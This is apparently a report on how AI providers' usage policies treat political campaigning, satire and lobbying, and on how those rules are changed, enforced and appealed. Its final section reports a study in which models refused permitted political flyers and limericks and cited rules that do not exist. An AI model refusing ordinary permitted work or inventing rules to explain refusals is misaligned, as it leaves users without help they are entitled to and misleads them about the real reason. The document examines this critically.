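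| Meta (Llama) | Allowed | Allowed unless they claim a human author | Allowed | Unclear: no exception for satire | Allowed unless they claim a human author |
| SpaceXSI | Unclear whether the speaker must disclose AI help | Unclear whether they need an AI label | Allowed | Unclear: "false light" | Unclear whether they need an AI label |
| Mistral | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear: "false" content forbidden | Allowed |
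| Midjourney | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Forbidden | Campaign pictures forbidden |
| ElevenLabs (2024 rules) | Forbidden as audio | Forbidden as voice messages | Forbidden as a voice bot | Not applicable | Forbidden as audio |
| Perplexity, according to Bernard | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The speech is the easiest case, since the six general-purpose providers at the top of the table either allow it outright or have no rule aimed at it. They disagree most about the chatbot. OpenAI forbids it even when it is honestly labeled, while Anthropic allows it with the label it requires on every public chatbot, political or not.

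The text messages are harder to judge. Anthropic objects to automated messages that "conceal" their artificial origin, and it is unclear whether a campaign conceals that origin by not mentioning it. Most people who get a text from a candidate's office probably don't assume that the candidate typed it, but a message that begins "Hi, it's Maria, I just got home from the school meeting" suggests that a particular person wrote it. It is also debatable whether a message counts as automated when a staff member has read it. Given these uncertainties, a cautious campaign would label the messages as AI-generated.

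Meta's slightly different rule bars the campaign from representing the output as human-generated. A campaign that doesn't say who wrote the output would seem to comply, but Maria's message looks like a breach.

The picture of the incumbent is the least certain case. OpenAI forbids using people's likeness without their consent in ways that "could confuse authenticity". A photorealistic picture can fool people, especially if it is shared without its caption. But nobody would think that a mayor really bathes in parking fines, so there is a good case for allowing a single picture with a clear caption. If the campaign turned it into separate ads for twenty neighbourhoods, the rule against scaled messaging would apply even if the picture was obviously a joke.

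OpenAI's practice of turning some election pictures into cartoons doesn't answer the question, because the bathtub picture doesn't show election interference or discourage anyone from voting.

Of these providers, only Anthropic has a policy that expressly protects satire, as an exception to its ban on impersonation and fake personas. Anthropic has no model that generates images, as Bernard points out, but the exception would still help someone who used Claude to write the caption or a mock speech by the incumbent.

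### Four kinds of rule

The main providers regulate different aspects of political use. OpenAI prohibits political use at scale, Anthropic, Google and Mistral prohibit political deception, and Midjourney and ElevenLabs have banned certain political subject matter. SpaceXSI, and Meta in its Llama policies, have no political rule and rely on general bans on fraud and impersonation. Most of the companies with political rules also have such general bans.

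Each approach affects different people. A rule against scale mainly restricts organised campaigns, including honest ones, and still allows a lone supporter to write an angry speech. A rule against deception allows an honest campaign to send as many messages as it likes, but forbids even a lone supporter from making up a quotation. A ban on the subject stops them all, including an honest volunteer who wants one poster.

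Providers also need different information to apply these rules. A provider can identify the subject of a request for "a poster for Ana's mayoral campaign" from the prompt alone, but it usually has to look at many requests together to judge scale. Whether a request is deceptive depends largely on facts outside the conversation, such as whether the incumbent raised parking fines and what the campaign will tell people about the picture. Midjourney's rule is therefore easier to apply to a single request than Anthropic's, but it forbids far more harmless work.

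The type of product may explain some of the differences. A cloned voice or realistic picture can do harm even without a campaign organisation behind it, which gives ElevenLabs and Midjourney a reason to avoid politics entirely. With the same rule, a company whose model writes text would have to turn away every candidate who wanted help with a speech. But the product does not determine the rule, since OpenAI and Google both offer image generation and neither bans all campaign pictures.

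A provider with no political rule can still restrict political speech through its general rules, which can be broader than political ones. SpaceXSI forbids "misleading others or not being transparent regarding your use of AI". Taken literally, this would forbid a candidate from delivering a speech written by Grok without saying so. The examples that follow are phishing, fake accounts and services that hide their true provider, so the company probably meant something much narrower. But a candidate would have to guess whether the speech is allowed, whereas OpenAI's policy explicitly allows help with speeches.

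### How clear and consistent are the rules?

These rules have trouble meeting two of Fuller's requirements for law, clarity and consistency. Many of them depend on the word "misleading." Suppose an incumbent voted against a city budget because it raised property taxes, and the budget also included money for a hospital. Her challenger's leaflet reads, "She voted against funding our hospital." The sentence is true but leaves out the reason for her vote, and supporters of the two candidates would disagree about whether it is misleading.

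Anthropic forbids "false or misleading information" about candidates, whether or not the user intends to mislead, so the challenger could break the rule while believing the leaflet was fair. Google's rule applies only if the user aims to deceive and the claim concerns a governmental or democratic process, which may or may not include a council vote. Mistral's rule covers content that is "deliberately misleading, false, or intended to deceive". It is unclear whether "deliberately" also applies to "false". If it does not, honest mistakes and most fiction break the rule.

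Requiring intent protects honest people but makes a rule harder to enforce, because a company can't tell from the leaflet what its author intended. Without that requirement, the company has to decide which political half-truths to forbid. When courts interpret vague words, they publish their reasons, so people gradually learn what the words mean. None of these policies includes worked examples of a misleading political claim. A few borderline cases like the hospital leaflet would help campaigns more than additional prohibitions.

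The rules on insults are just as loose, and they affect satire in particular. Google's usage policy forbids "the insulting of others", but its guidelines for what Gemini should write mention only malicious attacks, bullying, threats and similar abuse. Gemini could write a mild limerick calling a minister a windbag within these guidelines, while the person who asked for it might be breaking the usage policy. The policy's exception for artistic work might cover the limerick, but Google says only that it "may" make exceptions.

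Anthropic has a smaller version of the same problem. Its rule on impersonation makes an exception for satire, but its rule against shaming or humiliating individuals has no exceptions, and much of satire consists of humiliating politicians. The company surely doesn't intend to ban political cartoons, but cartoonists have to assume this because the rule doesn't say so.

Midjourney says that its list of rules is not exhaustive and that it may punish users for violating the spirit of the rules. It also warns that an input may be forbidden even if the system does not block it. The campaign ban clearly covers a poster with a candidate's name on it. It is harder to apply when someone makes a picture of a flooded street and posts it a week before an election, because that person may or may not be trying to influence the result.

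OpenAI's policy bans political campaigning, but its help article allows much of what campaigns do. Bernard noticed a similar contrast in June 2026 between the formal policy and OpenAI's election statement. The best argument that the policy and the help article are consistent is that the article only defines a term in the policy, as the definitions at the front of a statute do. OpenAI presents the article this way.

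Still, few people would expect "political campaigning" not to include writing a campaign speech. A careful volunteer who read only the policy would give up a use that OpenAI permits, so the rule would restrict them more than a less careful volunteer who read only the help article and wrote the speech.

OpenAI defines campaigning by scale, but the help article's examples of forbidden uses include creating campaign emails, posts and comments, with no mention of quantity. One supporter's Facebook post is presumably allowed, though the list alone suggests otherwise, because the examples illustrate a definition that requires scale and OpenAI's election page allows everyday writing. A volunteer could also ask ChatGPT for talking points, which OpenAI allows, and then break the rules outside ChatGPT by pasting the same words into a mass email.

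Lobbying is even less clear, because OpenAI forbids it in its policy and mentions the ban in its help article without defining lobbying. A trade association that asks ChatGPT to draft amendments to a bill is lobbying in the ordinary sense, but a tenant who wants help with a letter asking a council member to fix the heating in public housing is also trying to influence an official. It is hard to believe OpenAI wants to stop the tenant. Anthropic's earlier policy at least described what it meant by lobbying, which included direct communication with officials to influence legislation or policy.

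Changes to OpenAI's policy are also easier to follow than changes to its help article. OpenAI keeps a dated changelog at the end of the policy, links to the previous version and offers a form for update notifications. The help article, which contains most of the rules that matter to campaigns, has only a note that the company updated it a few days ago. A campaign that checked the article in September and again in November would have to compare its own saved copies to see what had changed.

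## How are the rules made, changed and enforced?

Staff at AI companies write the rules on political use, and the companies can change them whenever they like. OpenAI and Anthropic both had broad bans on political campaigning in 2024 and have since narrowed or clarified them. They have usually given users a few weeks' notice of a new policy, but they have explained some important changes poorly or not at all.

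### From approval to monitoring

The changelog in OpenAI's usage policy goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts. At the time, developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve an app before releasing it. In October 2022, OpenAI let them release apps without waiting for approval. In November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it stopped requiring developers to register their apps and relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

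From then on, a firm that wanted to sell a campaign tool did not have to tell OpenAI about it. OpenAI could only publish a rule and try to find out who was breaking it.

In March 2023, OpenAI banned people from using its models to build products for political campaigning or lobbying. That May, it enforced the ban against FiscalNote, a Washington company that sells data to lobbyists. FiscalNote had said in a press release that it would use ChatGPT to make the lobbying and advocacy industry more productive. According to Semafor, OpenAI told FiscalNote that it couldn't advertise the use of ChatGPT for politics. FiscalNote deleted the passage, added a note limiting the use of ChatGPT to "grassroots advocacy campaigns", and said it had never meant to break the rules.

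This case does not make clear where OpenAI drew the line. One of the two FiscalNote products, VoterVoice, helps well-funded interests send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. The other, SmartCheck, used ChatGPT to coach grassroots groups on their email campaigns, such as on subject lines and the number of links. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, although both products help people pressure politicians by email. The difference may have been the volume, the kind of customer, or just the wording of the press release.

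Later in 2023, Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team, who had helped to create the rules, told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and that OpenAI was trying to stop only "the scaled use". A developer quoted the interview on OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, along with the newspaper's report that OpenAI had revised its rules after the Times contacted it. The revised text specifically banned generating high volumes of campaign materials. The developer complained that a separate OpenAI policy on publishing content still seemed to rule out anything related to political campaigns.

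OpenAI's changelog has no entry between February 2023 and January 2024, so a campaign lawyer who relied on it would have missed the important revision to the political rules that followed the newspaper's questions. The changelog also omits the March ban, unless the February entry's mention of new guidance on high-risk industries refers to it.

The ban also did little to stop people from using ChatGPT for campaign messages. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* describes a 2023 Washington Post investigation that found users could still easily get ChatGPT to break the new rules.

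OpenAI rewrote the policy on 10 January 2024. The new text banned campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics", as quoted in Mozilla Foundation's *Open Source Research & Investigations* (2024). Five days later, OpenAI explained the ban in its plans for that year's elections. It did not yet understand how people might use its tools for personalised persuasion, and it would not let anyone build applications for campaigning "until we know more", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI knows its tech might get misused in major elections*.

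### Dean.Bot

The new policy was nine days old when OpenAI enforced it against a presidential candidate's supporters. The candidate, Dean Phillips, was a Democratic congressman from Minnesota challenging President Biden for the party's nomination. Two Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, Matt Krisiloff and Jed Somers, had started a super PAC called We Deserve Better to support him in the New Hampshire primary on 23 January. A super PAC may raise unlimited money to help a candidate as long as it doesn't coordinate its spending with the campaign. The hedge fund manager Bill Ackman gave We Deserve Better $1 million.

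The super PAC hired the AI startup Delphi to build Dean.Bot on OpenAI's technology. Voters could talk in real time with an imitation of Phillips on the bot's website. The bot carried a disclaimer identifying it as an AI tool (NY1, 2024).

OpenAI suspended Delphi's account late on Friday 19 January, and Delphi took down the bot, which had been online for only a few days. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, OpenAI said it had removed a developer who was "knowingly violating" its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent. Delphi replied on Sunday that it had mistakenly believed OpenAI's terms allowed the bot. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI suspends startup that used GPT-4 model to impersonate presidential candidate* (2024) described the suspension as OpenAI's first such action against a developer.

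Delphi had a weak case under the written rules. OpenAI's election plans, published four days before the suspension, barred developers from building applications for campaigning, and also chatbots that pretend to be candidates. The campaigning ban had no exception for bots with disclaimers, though Delphi may have thought that its disclaimer made the bot acceptable, and the disclaimer did make the bot more honest. OpenAI did not explain in its statement how it knew that Delphi had broken the rules on purpose.

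Consent would not have been enough to save the bot either, because it would have answered only the charge of impersonation. If the super PAC had asked Congressman Phillips for permission to use his voice, the request could also have looked like the coordination that super PACs must avoid.

It is less clear what prompted OpenAI to act. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips* describes the ban as a response to a Washington Post story that linked Ackman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the super PAC. GZERO Media reported that an early OpenAI employee ran the super PAC. OpenAI therefore had a reason to avoid looking lenient, but the timing alone does not prove that the story caused the ban.

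Dean.Bot had a public website named after a candidate, and FiscalNote had put out a press release, so neither was hard to find. A consultant who quietly connected OpenAI's models to a mailing list would have been much harder to notice. These two cases are therefore weak evidence of how well OpenAI could detect ordinary violations at the time.

### The Munich accord

Four weeks after the suspension, at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok, X and other companies signed an accord on deceptive AI in that year's elections. According to Just Security (2024), it covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures, or that give voters false information about when, where or how to vote.

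The companies' seven goals were to prevent deceptive election content, attach signals showing where files came from, detect fakes, respond to incidents, learn from one another, educate the public and help society become more resilient. They also promised to publish their policies on such content and to keep talking to civil society groups and academics. These commitments ran through 2024.

The accord was much narrower than OpenAI's own policy. It did not mention AI-written text, so it did not cover misleading emails, however many were sent, and it placed no limits on honest campaigning. It covered a realistic video of an invented riot only if the video faked a key figure or misinformed people about voting.

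Just Security mainly criticized the companies for being vague. They promised "reasonable precautions" without defining "reasonable", and did not explain in their own policies whether software or staff would enforce the rules. That made it hard for outsiders to show that a company had broken its promise.

Some companies also limited their products without changing what users were allowed to do. In December 2023, Google announced that, as a precaution, it would restrict which election questions its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) would answer. By June 2026, Gemini was answering election questions when Bernard tried it.

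### Anthropic widens its ban, then narrows it

In September 2023, Anthropic listed political campaigning and lobbying among the uses it prohibited for businesses. The rule covered political advocacy and targeted campaigns to influence elections or referendums. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) explained that Anthropic was being cautious because generative AI was so new. It also said that nobody could use Claude for targeted political campaigns, although the 2023 text had addressed that rule to businesses.

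In the policy that took effect on 6 June 2024, Anthropic moved the ban into the standards for all users and extended it to promoting any political "candidate, party, issue or position". Read literally, the ban covered a student who asked Claude for help with a letter to the local paper in favour of a bicycle lane.

Anthropic presented the change as a clarification, saying in a 28 May update to its election post that it had made the definitions of lobbying and campaigning clearer. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, Anthropic's article for users, summarised the changes without mentioning politics. It listed more detail on who was covered, new categories of risk and new disclosure duties. The student could have read the whole summary without learning that the letter was now against the rules.

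A year later, on 15 August, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced that narrower rules would replace the blanket ban the following month. Users had complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic still considered AI's influence on democratic processes a prominent risk, but would now prohibit only deceptive or disruptive uses and those that involved targeting voters.

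This is the best explanation either company has given for changing its political rules. It identifies the old rule, the people that rule hindered and the remaining risk. But Anthropic did not say how many users had complained, or whether it had seen less abuse in the 2024 elections than it had feared.

Anthropic has since dropped the ban on targeting as well. The 2025 policy prohibited personalised vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data. The policy in force since 12 November 2026 has five rules on democratic processes, none of which mentions targeting. A campaign with a voter list can now apparently ask Claude for one honest letter to retired teachers and another to young renters, even if the campaign used individual data to choose the recipients.

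Some privacy rules still limit honest targeting. Anthropic bans tracking people without their consent. It also forbids building profiles of people from several sources for sale or disclosure without their knowledge, but only if the profiling serves another prohibited use. Honest targeting is no longer prohibited, so the profiling rule would rarely stop it.

In the policy, Anthropic gives no reason for the change beyond a general remark that it updates its rules as technology and risks evolve. ConductAtlas, which uses software to summarise changes in companies' terms, lists new language on weapons, cybersecurity research and warnings, but does not mention targeting.

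Anthropic seems to have been losing interest in the targeting rule for some time. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), which the company published in April while the rule was still in force, leaves targeting out of its summary of the election rules. Anthropic also tested whether Claude would comply with legitimate election requests, such as creating campaign content, much of which the company's policy would have forbidden two years earlier.

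### OpenAI returns to scale

OpenAI shortened its policy in October 2025, when it replaced rules for separate services with a single set for all its products. It removed the passage about materials for specific demographics, which left "political campaigning" and "lobbying" unexplained. OpenAI's changelog mentions the single set of rules but not the effect on the rules about politics.

In 2026, OpenAI gave a definition in its help article that limits the campaigning ban to scaled campaign messaging, which is essentially what Malfacini had told The New York Times three years earlier. That interview was a better guide to the rule than the October 2025 policy alone.

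OpenAI's reason for the ban has also changed. In 2024, the company said it needed to learn more about persuasion. Now it says society needs more time to adapt. Research could have settled the first concern, but the second depends on how society adapts to AI, which is much harder to measure.

### Notice and outside influence

In every case above except the Munich accord, one company made the decision alone. Malfacini is the only employee these sources name as having helped write the rules. The table lists the main changes to the two companies' political rules.

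| Change | Published reason | Notice | Known influence from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bans campaign products, March 2023 | None in the changelog | None in the changelog | None named |
| OpenAI specifies high volumes, 2023 | Only scaled use is the problem | None in the changelog | A newspaper's questions |
| OpenAI rewrites its policy, January 2024 | Too little knowledge of personalised persuasion | The changelog gives one date | None named |
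| Anthropic extends its ban to all users, June 2024 | Clearer definitions | At least 9 days | Meetings with policymakers and civil society that year |
| Anthropic allows honest campaigning, September 2025 | The old ban hindered legitimate work | 31 days | Users' complaints |
| OpenAI adopts one policy for all products, October 2025 | Consistency across products | At least 26 days | None named |
| OpenAI defines scaled campaign messaging, 2026 | Society needs time to adapt | The help article does not give a starting date | None named |
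| Anthropic drops its ban on voter targeting, November 2026 | Only a general remark about evolving risks | At least 22 days | None named |

Two of the minimum periods come from dated copies of the policies. A 3 October 2025 printout of OpenAI's policy already includes wording that took effect on 29 October, and ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's latest policy on 21 October 2026.

Three or four weeks' notice gives most people time to read a new policy, but a small firm that has built a canvassing app around one model may need longer if it has to rebuild the app in the middle of a campaign. Anthropic's latest change did not cause this problem, because it loosened the rule on targeting and took effect nine days after the US midterms. OpenAI, however, was already using its cartoon treatment of some election images when it announced the change on 20 October, two weeks before the vote.

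Anthropic offers to email customers when it updates its usage policy, and OpenAI has a sign-up form for updates. People who use Claude through another company's app would normally hear about a change only if that company told them.

The two clearest cases of outside influence involved paying users and a major newspaper. Klonick found that social networks also often revised their rules under pressure from the press and organised groups. People who receive political messages have no comparable way to complain to the model's provider, since they usually don't know which model wrote the messages.

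Anthropic works with outside experts mainly on how its models behave. Its *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes tests designed with subject-matter experts, who looked for bias, misinformation and ways to misuse Claude. In 2026, the company was working with the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Free Speech (based at Vanderbilt University) on a review of how its models handle free expression. None of the policy announcements mentions a draft that outsiders could comment on before it took effect.

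Brazil's electoral court has forced companies to be more open by requiring platforms with more than five million users in the country to submit plans by 16 August 2026 explaining how they would protect that year's elections. OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) runs to more than 70 pages and covers ChatGPT's risks to the electoral process and the measures against them. OpenAI (2026) also tells Brazilians how to report election problems. An expert interviewed by Tech Policy Press questioned whether the court could follow up on every plan. Still, the court set the questions and the deadline, whereas no public authority did so for any of the policy changes in the table.

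### How the companies look for violations

Both companies use software to find most violations and people to investigate some of them. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material. OpenAI also accepts reports from the public, and says staff "may" review what the software flags.

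In May 2023, OpenAI told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large volumes of text that seemed related to campaigns or lobbying. Software can count messages fairly easily, but it would have had trouble telling a campaign from a civics class writing thirty practice speeches for invented candidates.

Anthropic described a wider set of methods before the 2024 US election. It changed prompts on Claude.ai, audited how customers used its API, and had people check the automated systems. It also worked with Amazon and Google, because many customers use Claude through those companies' cloud services. By 2026, it had a threat intelligence team to investigate coordinated abuse.

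These investigators produce the most detailed public accounts of political enforcement. OpenAI has published reports on misuse since February 2024. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) summarises one from February 2026, in which OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations, including a smear campaign against Japan's first woman prime minister.

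Threat reports show that AI companies act against covert propaganda, sometimes when a government may be involved. But the companies choose which cases to describe, and rarely choose borderline ones. For example, a volunteer who lost an account for writing fifty versions of a leaflet would probably never appear in a threat report.

In January 2024, OpenAI's image generator was supposed to decline requests for pictures of real people, including candidates. OpenAI now takes a milder approach to some election requests by producing cartoons, which are meant to keep people from mistaking an imagined scene for evidence while still allowing illustration and social commentary. A user who circulates a cartoon with the wrong election day to keep people from voting still breaks the rule against election interference.

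### What a sanctioned user receives

The usual penalties range from a warning to loss of the account, but neither company promises to go through every step. OpenAI says that a warning does not by itself restrict an account, some suspensions are temporary, and repeated violations can lead to permanent closure. It considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has broken the rules before. Discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure.

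Anthropic's policies have described its penalties differently over the years. The 2023 policy mentioned warnings and changes to a user's safety settings. The 2024 policy listed only throttling, suspension and termination, and the 2026 policy mentioned warnings again. These changes in wording may have made little difference in practice, since Anthropic said in February 2024 that it normally warned users who misused Claude and suspended them only in extreme cases.

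OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about whether it tells sanctioned users the reasons for its decision. According to its transparency page, the company "may" notify users and explain its decision. Its help article tells users whose accounts OpenAI has closed to look for the reason in the notice they received, but also explains what to do if they lost access without getting an email. So some users evidently find out only when they can't log in.

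To appeal, a user follows the link in OpenAI's email or fills in a form. OpenAI asks for account details and an explanation of why the decision was wrong, which is hard to write without knowing the violation. On a page about British online safety law, OpenAI says it aims to finish reviews within 10 business days but may take longer over complex cases. It doesn't promise to restore anyone's account.

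Anthropic's appeal form works only for people who log in with the banned account. Anthropic says its Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled. That team also designs the systems that detect violations, so the appeal stays within the department that made the decision. An internal review can correct a simple mistake, but it would not meet Waldron's requirement of a hearing. Banned users on most individual plans can also export their data.

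A few users have described receiving much less. In *Sudden OpenAI Account Ban with No Explanation*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called nextfav wrote that they did not know which rule they had supposedly broken or whether a person had been involved in the decision. No AI Lockout, a campaign against unexplained bans, published the case of an Anthropic customer whose notice mentioned the company's policy but no specific act. Neither case is known to involve politics, and a handful of complaints can't show how common such notices are. But a user who has to guess which of fifty prompts was the problem can't appeal properly or avoid repeating the mistake.

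German and EU law have their own requirements for how companies give reasons and handle complaints, so users in Europe may be entitled to more than the companies promise on these pages.

### The published numbers

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. They do not show how many cases involved politics.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
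|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

The figures come from Anthropic's reports for late 2024, early 2025, late 2025 and early 2026, except for the number of bans in late 2025. That number comes from No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, which copied it from Anthropic's site.

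Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its other terms or for being in unsupported countries, so the increase doesn't measure how much users' behavior changed. For example, a crackdown on automatically created accounts could greatly increase bans with no change in what ordinary people wrote.

The rise in successful appeals is more worrying. The number of bans Anthropic overturned was about 3% of the number of appeals it received in 2025, but nearly 11% in the first half of 2026. The company may have made more mistakes, or become more willing to admit them. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the 11% figure doesn't mean that one ban in ten is mistaken. Still, 42,000 accounts is a lot to ban by mistake, and that number leaves out people who were wrongly banned but didn't appeal.

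The number of bans also raises doubts about human review. In February 2024, Anthropic described how it handled election misuse and said that careful human review accompanied severe actions such as suspensions. In early 2026, it was banning about 63,000 accounts a day. Staff may still review political cases, but they could hardly have reviewed every ban carefully.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows figures for government requests for user data and reports of child sexual abuse material. It does not show total bans or appeals.

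More detailed figures exist for the EU because the DSA requires them. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sorts its moderation decisions by type of violation and by penalty. But it counts warnings as suspensions, so the suspension figures don't show how many people lost access. The report also leaves out users outside the EU. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is even narrower, covering only certain features of Claude.ai.

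To judge how a company enforces its political rules, an outsider would need to know how many accounts it had sanctioned for campaigning, deception or election interference, how many of those users appealed, and how many got their accounts back. The headline figures from Anthropic and OpenAI don't show any of this. A company's totals would look much the same whether it closed the accounts of ten campaign volunteers a year or ten thousand.

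### Different terms for governments

Some government customers don't have to follow the same rules as everyone else. Since at least June 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if it considers the safeguards adequate. The policy doesn't limit these exceptions to particular rules or require Anthropic to publish them.

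Anthropic has described one set of exceptions, made when it offered its Claude 3 models to US intelligence agencies. It let selected agencies use the models for legally authorised analysis of foreign intelligence, such as fighting human trafficking, uncovering covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military action. The bans on disinformation campaigns and censorship stayed in place for those contracts, but the general clause does not oblige Anthropic to keep them in later ones.

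OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited use for national security or intelligence unless the company had reviewed and approved it. The policy gave no criteria for approval, so agencies had to ask the company, and the public could not predict which uses it would approve.

Private exceptions are hard to reconcile with Fuller's requirement that rules be general. There are good reasons to treat an intelligence agency differently from a teenager using a chatbot, and none of the exceptions Anthropic has described would help a politician win votes. But a clause in Anthropic's policy lets a ministry run by the governing party try to negotiate its own terms. An opposition party can't use that clause, because it isn't a government customer.

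## Do the models' answers match the written rules?

Models' answers often do not match the written rules. Researchers have found models refusing to write political texts that no published rule forbids, and sometimes writing texts that a rule did forbid. The response depends heavily on the model version, which politician the text attacks, and whether the user wants a list of arguments or something to post online. Usage policies contain little about these factors.

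### Flyers and limericks about ten governments

In March 2026, the Oversight Board tested whether models apply one country's speech laws in another by sending seven requests to ten models from an Australian internet address. Five of the places it asked about (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly ever enforce them.

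In each place, the Board chose four targets: a high office, a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It made every request five times, since a model's answers can vary, and collected 13,524 answers. Software sorted these into refusals and compliance, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a test sample. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no part in the research, which included tests of a Meta model.

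Two of the seven requests, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for criticism. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% about the restrictive ones, but the rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals for permissive places | Refusals for restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
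| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly two thirds of the requests about restrictive places. Claude Opus 4.1 also refused 47.5% of the requests about four democracies (Chile, Japan, the UK and the US). GPT-5.2 was about equally cautious everywhere, so users in free countries might find it unhelpful but would have little reason to accuse it of protecting dictators.

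The Board also fitted a statistical model that allowed for refusal rates to differ among AI models, places and targets. It estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for a restrictive place as for a permissive one. Odds compare refusals with compliance, so this does not mean 8.6 times as many refusals. A model that refused one in ten requests about permissive places would refuse nearly half of those about restrictive ones. The confidence interval is very wide, from 2.75 to 27.1. Asking each question fifty times instead of five would not narrow it much, because the comparison rests on only ten places.

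Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It is a democracy that does not punish criticism of its leaders, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. A local speech law can't be the reason, but the model may have learned to treat anything related to the dispute between China and Taiwan as sensitive.

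Some of the Board's figures for Taiwan seem to be mislabeled. They show Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of these requests, but the Board reports elsewhere that this model refused no requests in the study. The figures would fit the other results if the Google and DeepSeek labels were swapped with each other, and the two OpenAI labels were too. DeepSeek-V3.2 would then have refused a quarter of the Taiwan requests, which is also more plausible for a Chinese model.

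A more serious problem is that the flyer request began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned, whereas the Board worries about demonstrators in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The request for a flyer against the Thai king therefore implied that somebody would hand it out in Thailand, where they might go to prison for it. Several refusals mentioned such risks.

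Safety probably explains part of the difference. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and the limerick request did not mention a protest. But a limerick about a king is not very dangerous to someone outside the country, and protesters inside it may prefer to judge the danger for themselves.

### Rules that do not seem to exist

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against each of Xi Jinping, King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. It refused four of five against President Erdogan of Turkey, and in one of those answers it said that a ban on flyers against world leaders "applies to any political figure, regardless of country." But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against Charles III.

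Anthropic's usage policy has no rule against criticising heads of state. A secret rule that applied to every country would also have stopped the Trump flyers. The Board concluded that, as far as it could tell, the models cited rules that did not exist.

Other models refused different flyers. Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer against Erdogan but refused three of five against Xi, four of five against the Thai king and all five against King Norodom Sihamoni of Cambodia. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi and the two kings, but only one of five against bin Salman.

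Some results look more like chance than like any rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote three of the five flyers against Shigeru Ishiba, the Board's Japanese example, and refused the other two. A policy on such flyers would apply equally to all five. But under the settings the Board used, a language model picks its words partly at random, so it can write the flyer in one answer and refuse in the next.

A model's explanation for a refusal is poor evidence of the actual cause because the model has no reliable record of how its training led to the refusal. One can still test the explanation against the model's other answers. If Claude refused because of a rule about all leaders, it should also have refused to attack Trump, but it did not.

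Gemini's remarks about lèse-majesté laws fit its behavior better, since it refused most flyers against the Thai and Cambodian kings and wrote all of those against Charles III. But a model that had merely been trained on thousands of sentences linking the Thai king with that law might behave the same way. So an explanation can predict the refusals correctly without describing their cause.

False explanations also make unequal treatment harder to notice. A Turkish exile who reads that the ban applies to every politician has no reason to check by asking for a Trump flyer.

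The Board could not establish why the models behaved as they did. It suspects that weak, inconsistent differences come from the training data, and that more consistent ones come from the later training in which a company shapes a model's conduct. Separate research shows that training data can have such effects without anyone at the company intending them. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, reports on a paper published in Nature in May, for which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers attributed the difference to training text that governments had influenced, though they found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots.

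### Opinions and violence

Three of the Board's requests were yes-or-no questions: whether a leader or institution had done a good job, whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it. Models refused to answer 41% of these questions for both groups of places. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash refused most often, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost always answered.

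Gemini 3 Flash wrote a flyer against anyone but seldom gave an opinion of its own. Google evidently separated what a user may say from what the model should say. Someone who tested the model only with opinion questions would have wrongly concluded that it avoided political criticism.

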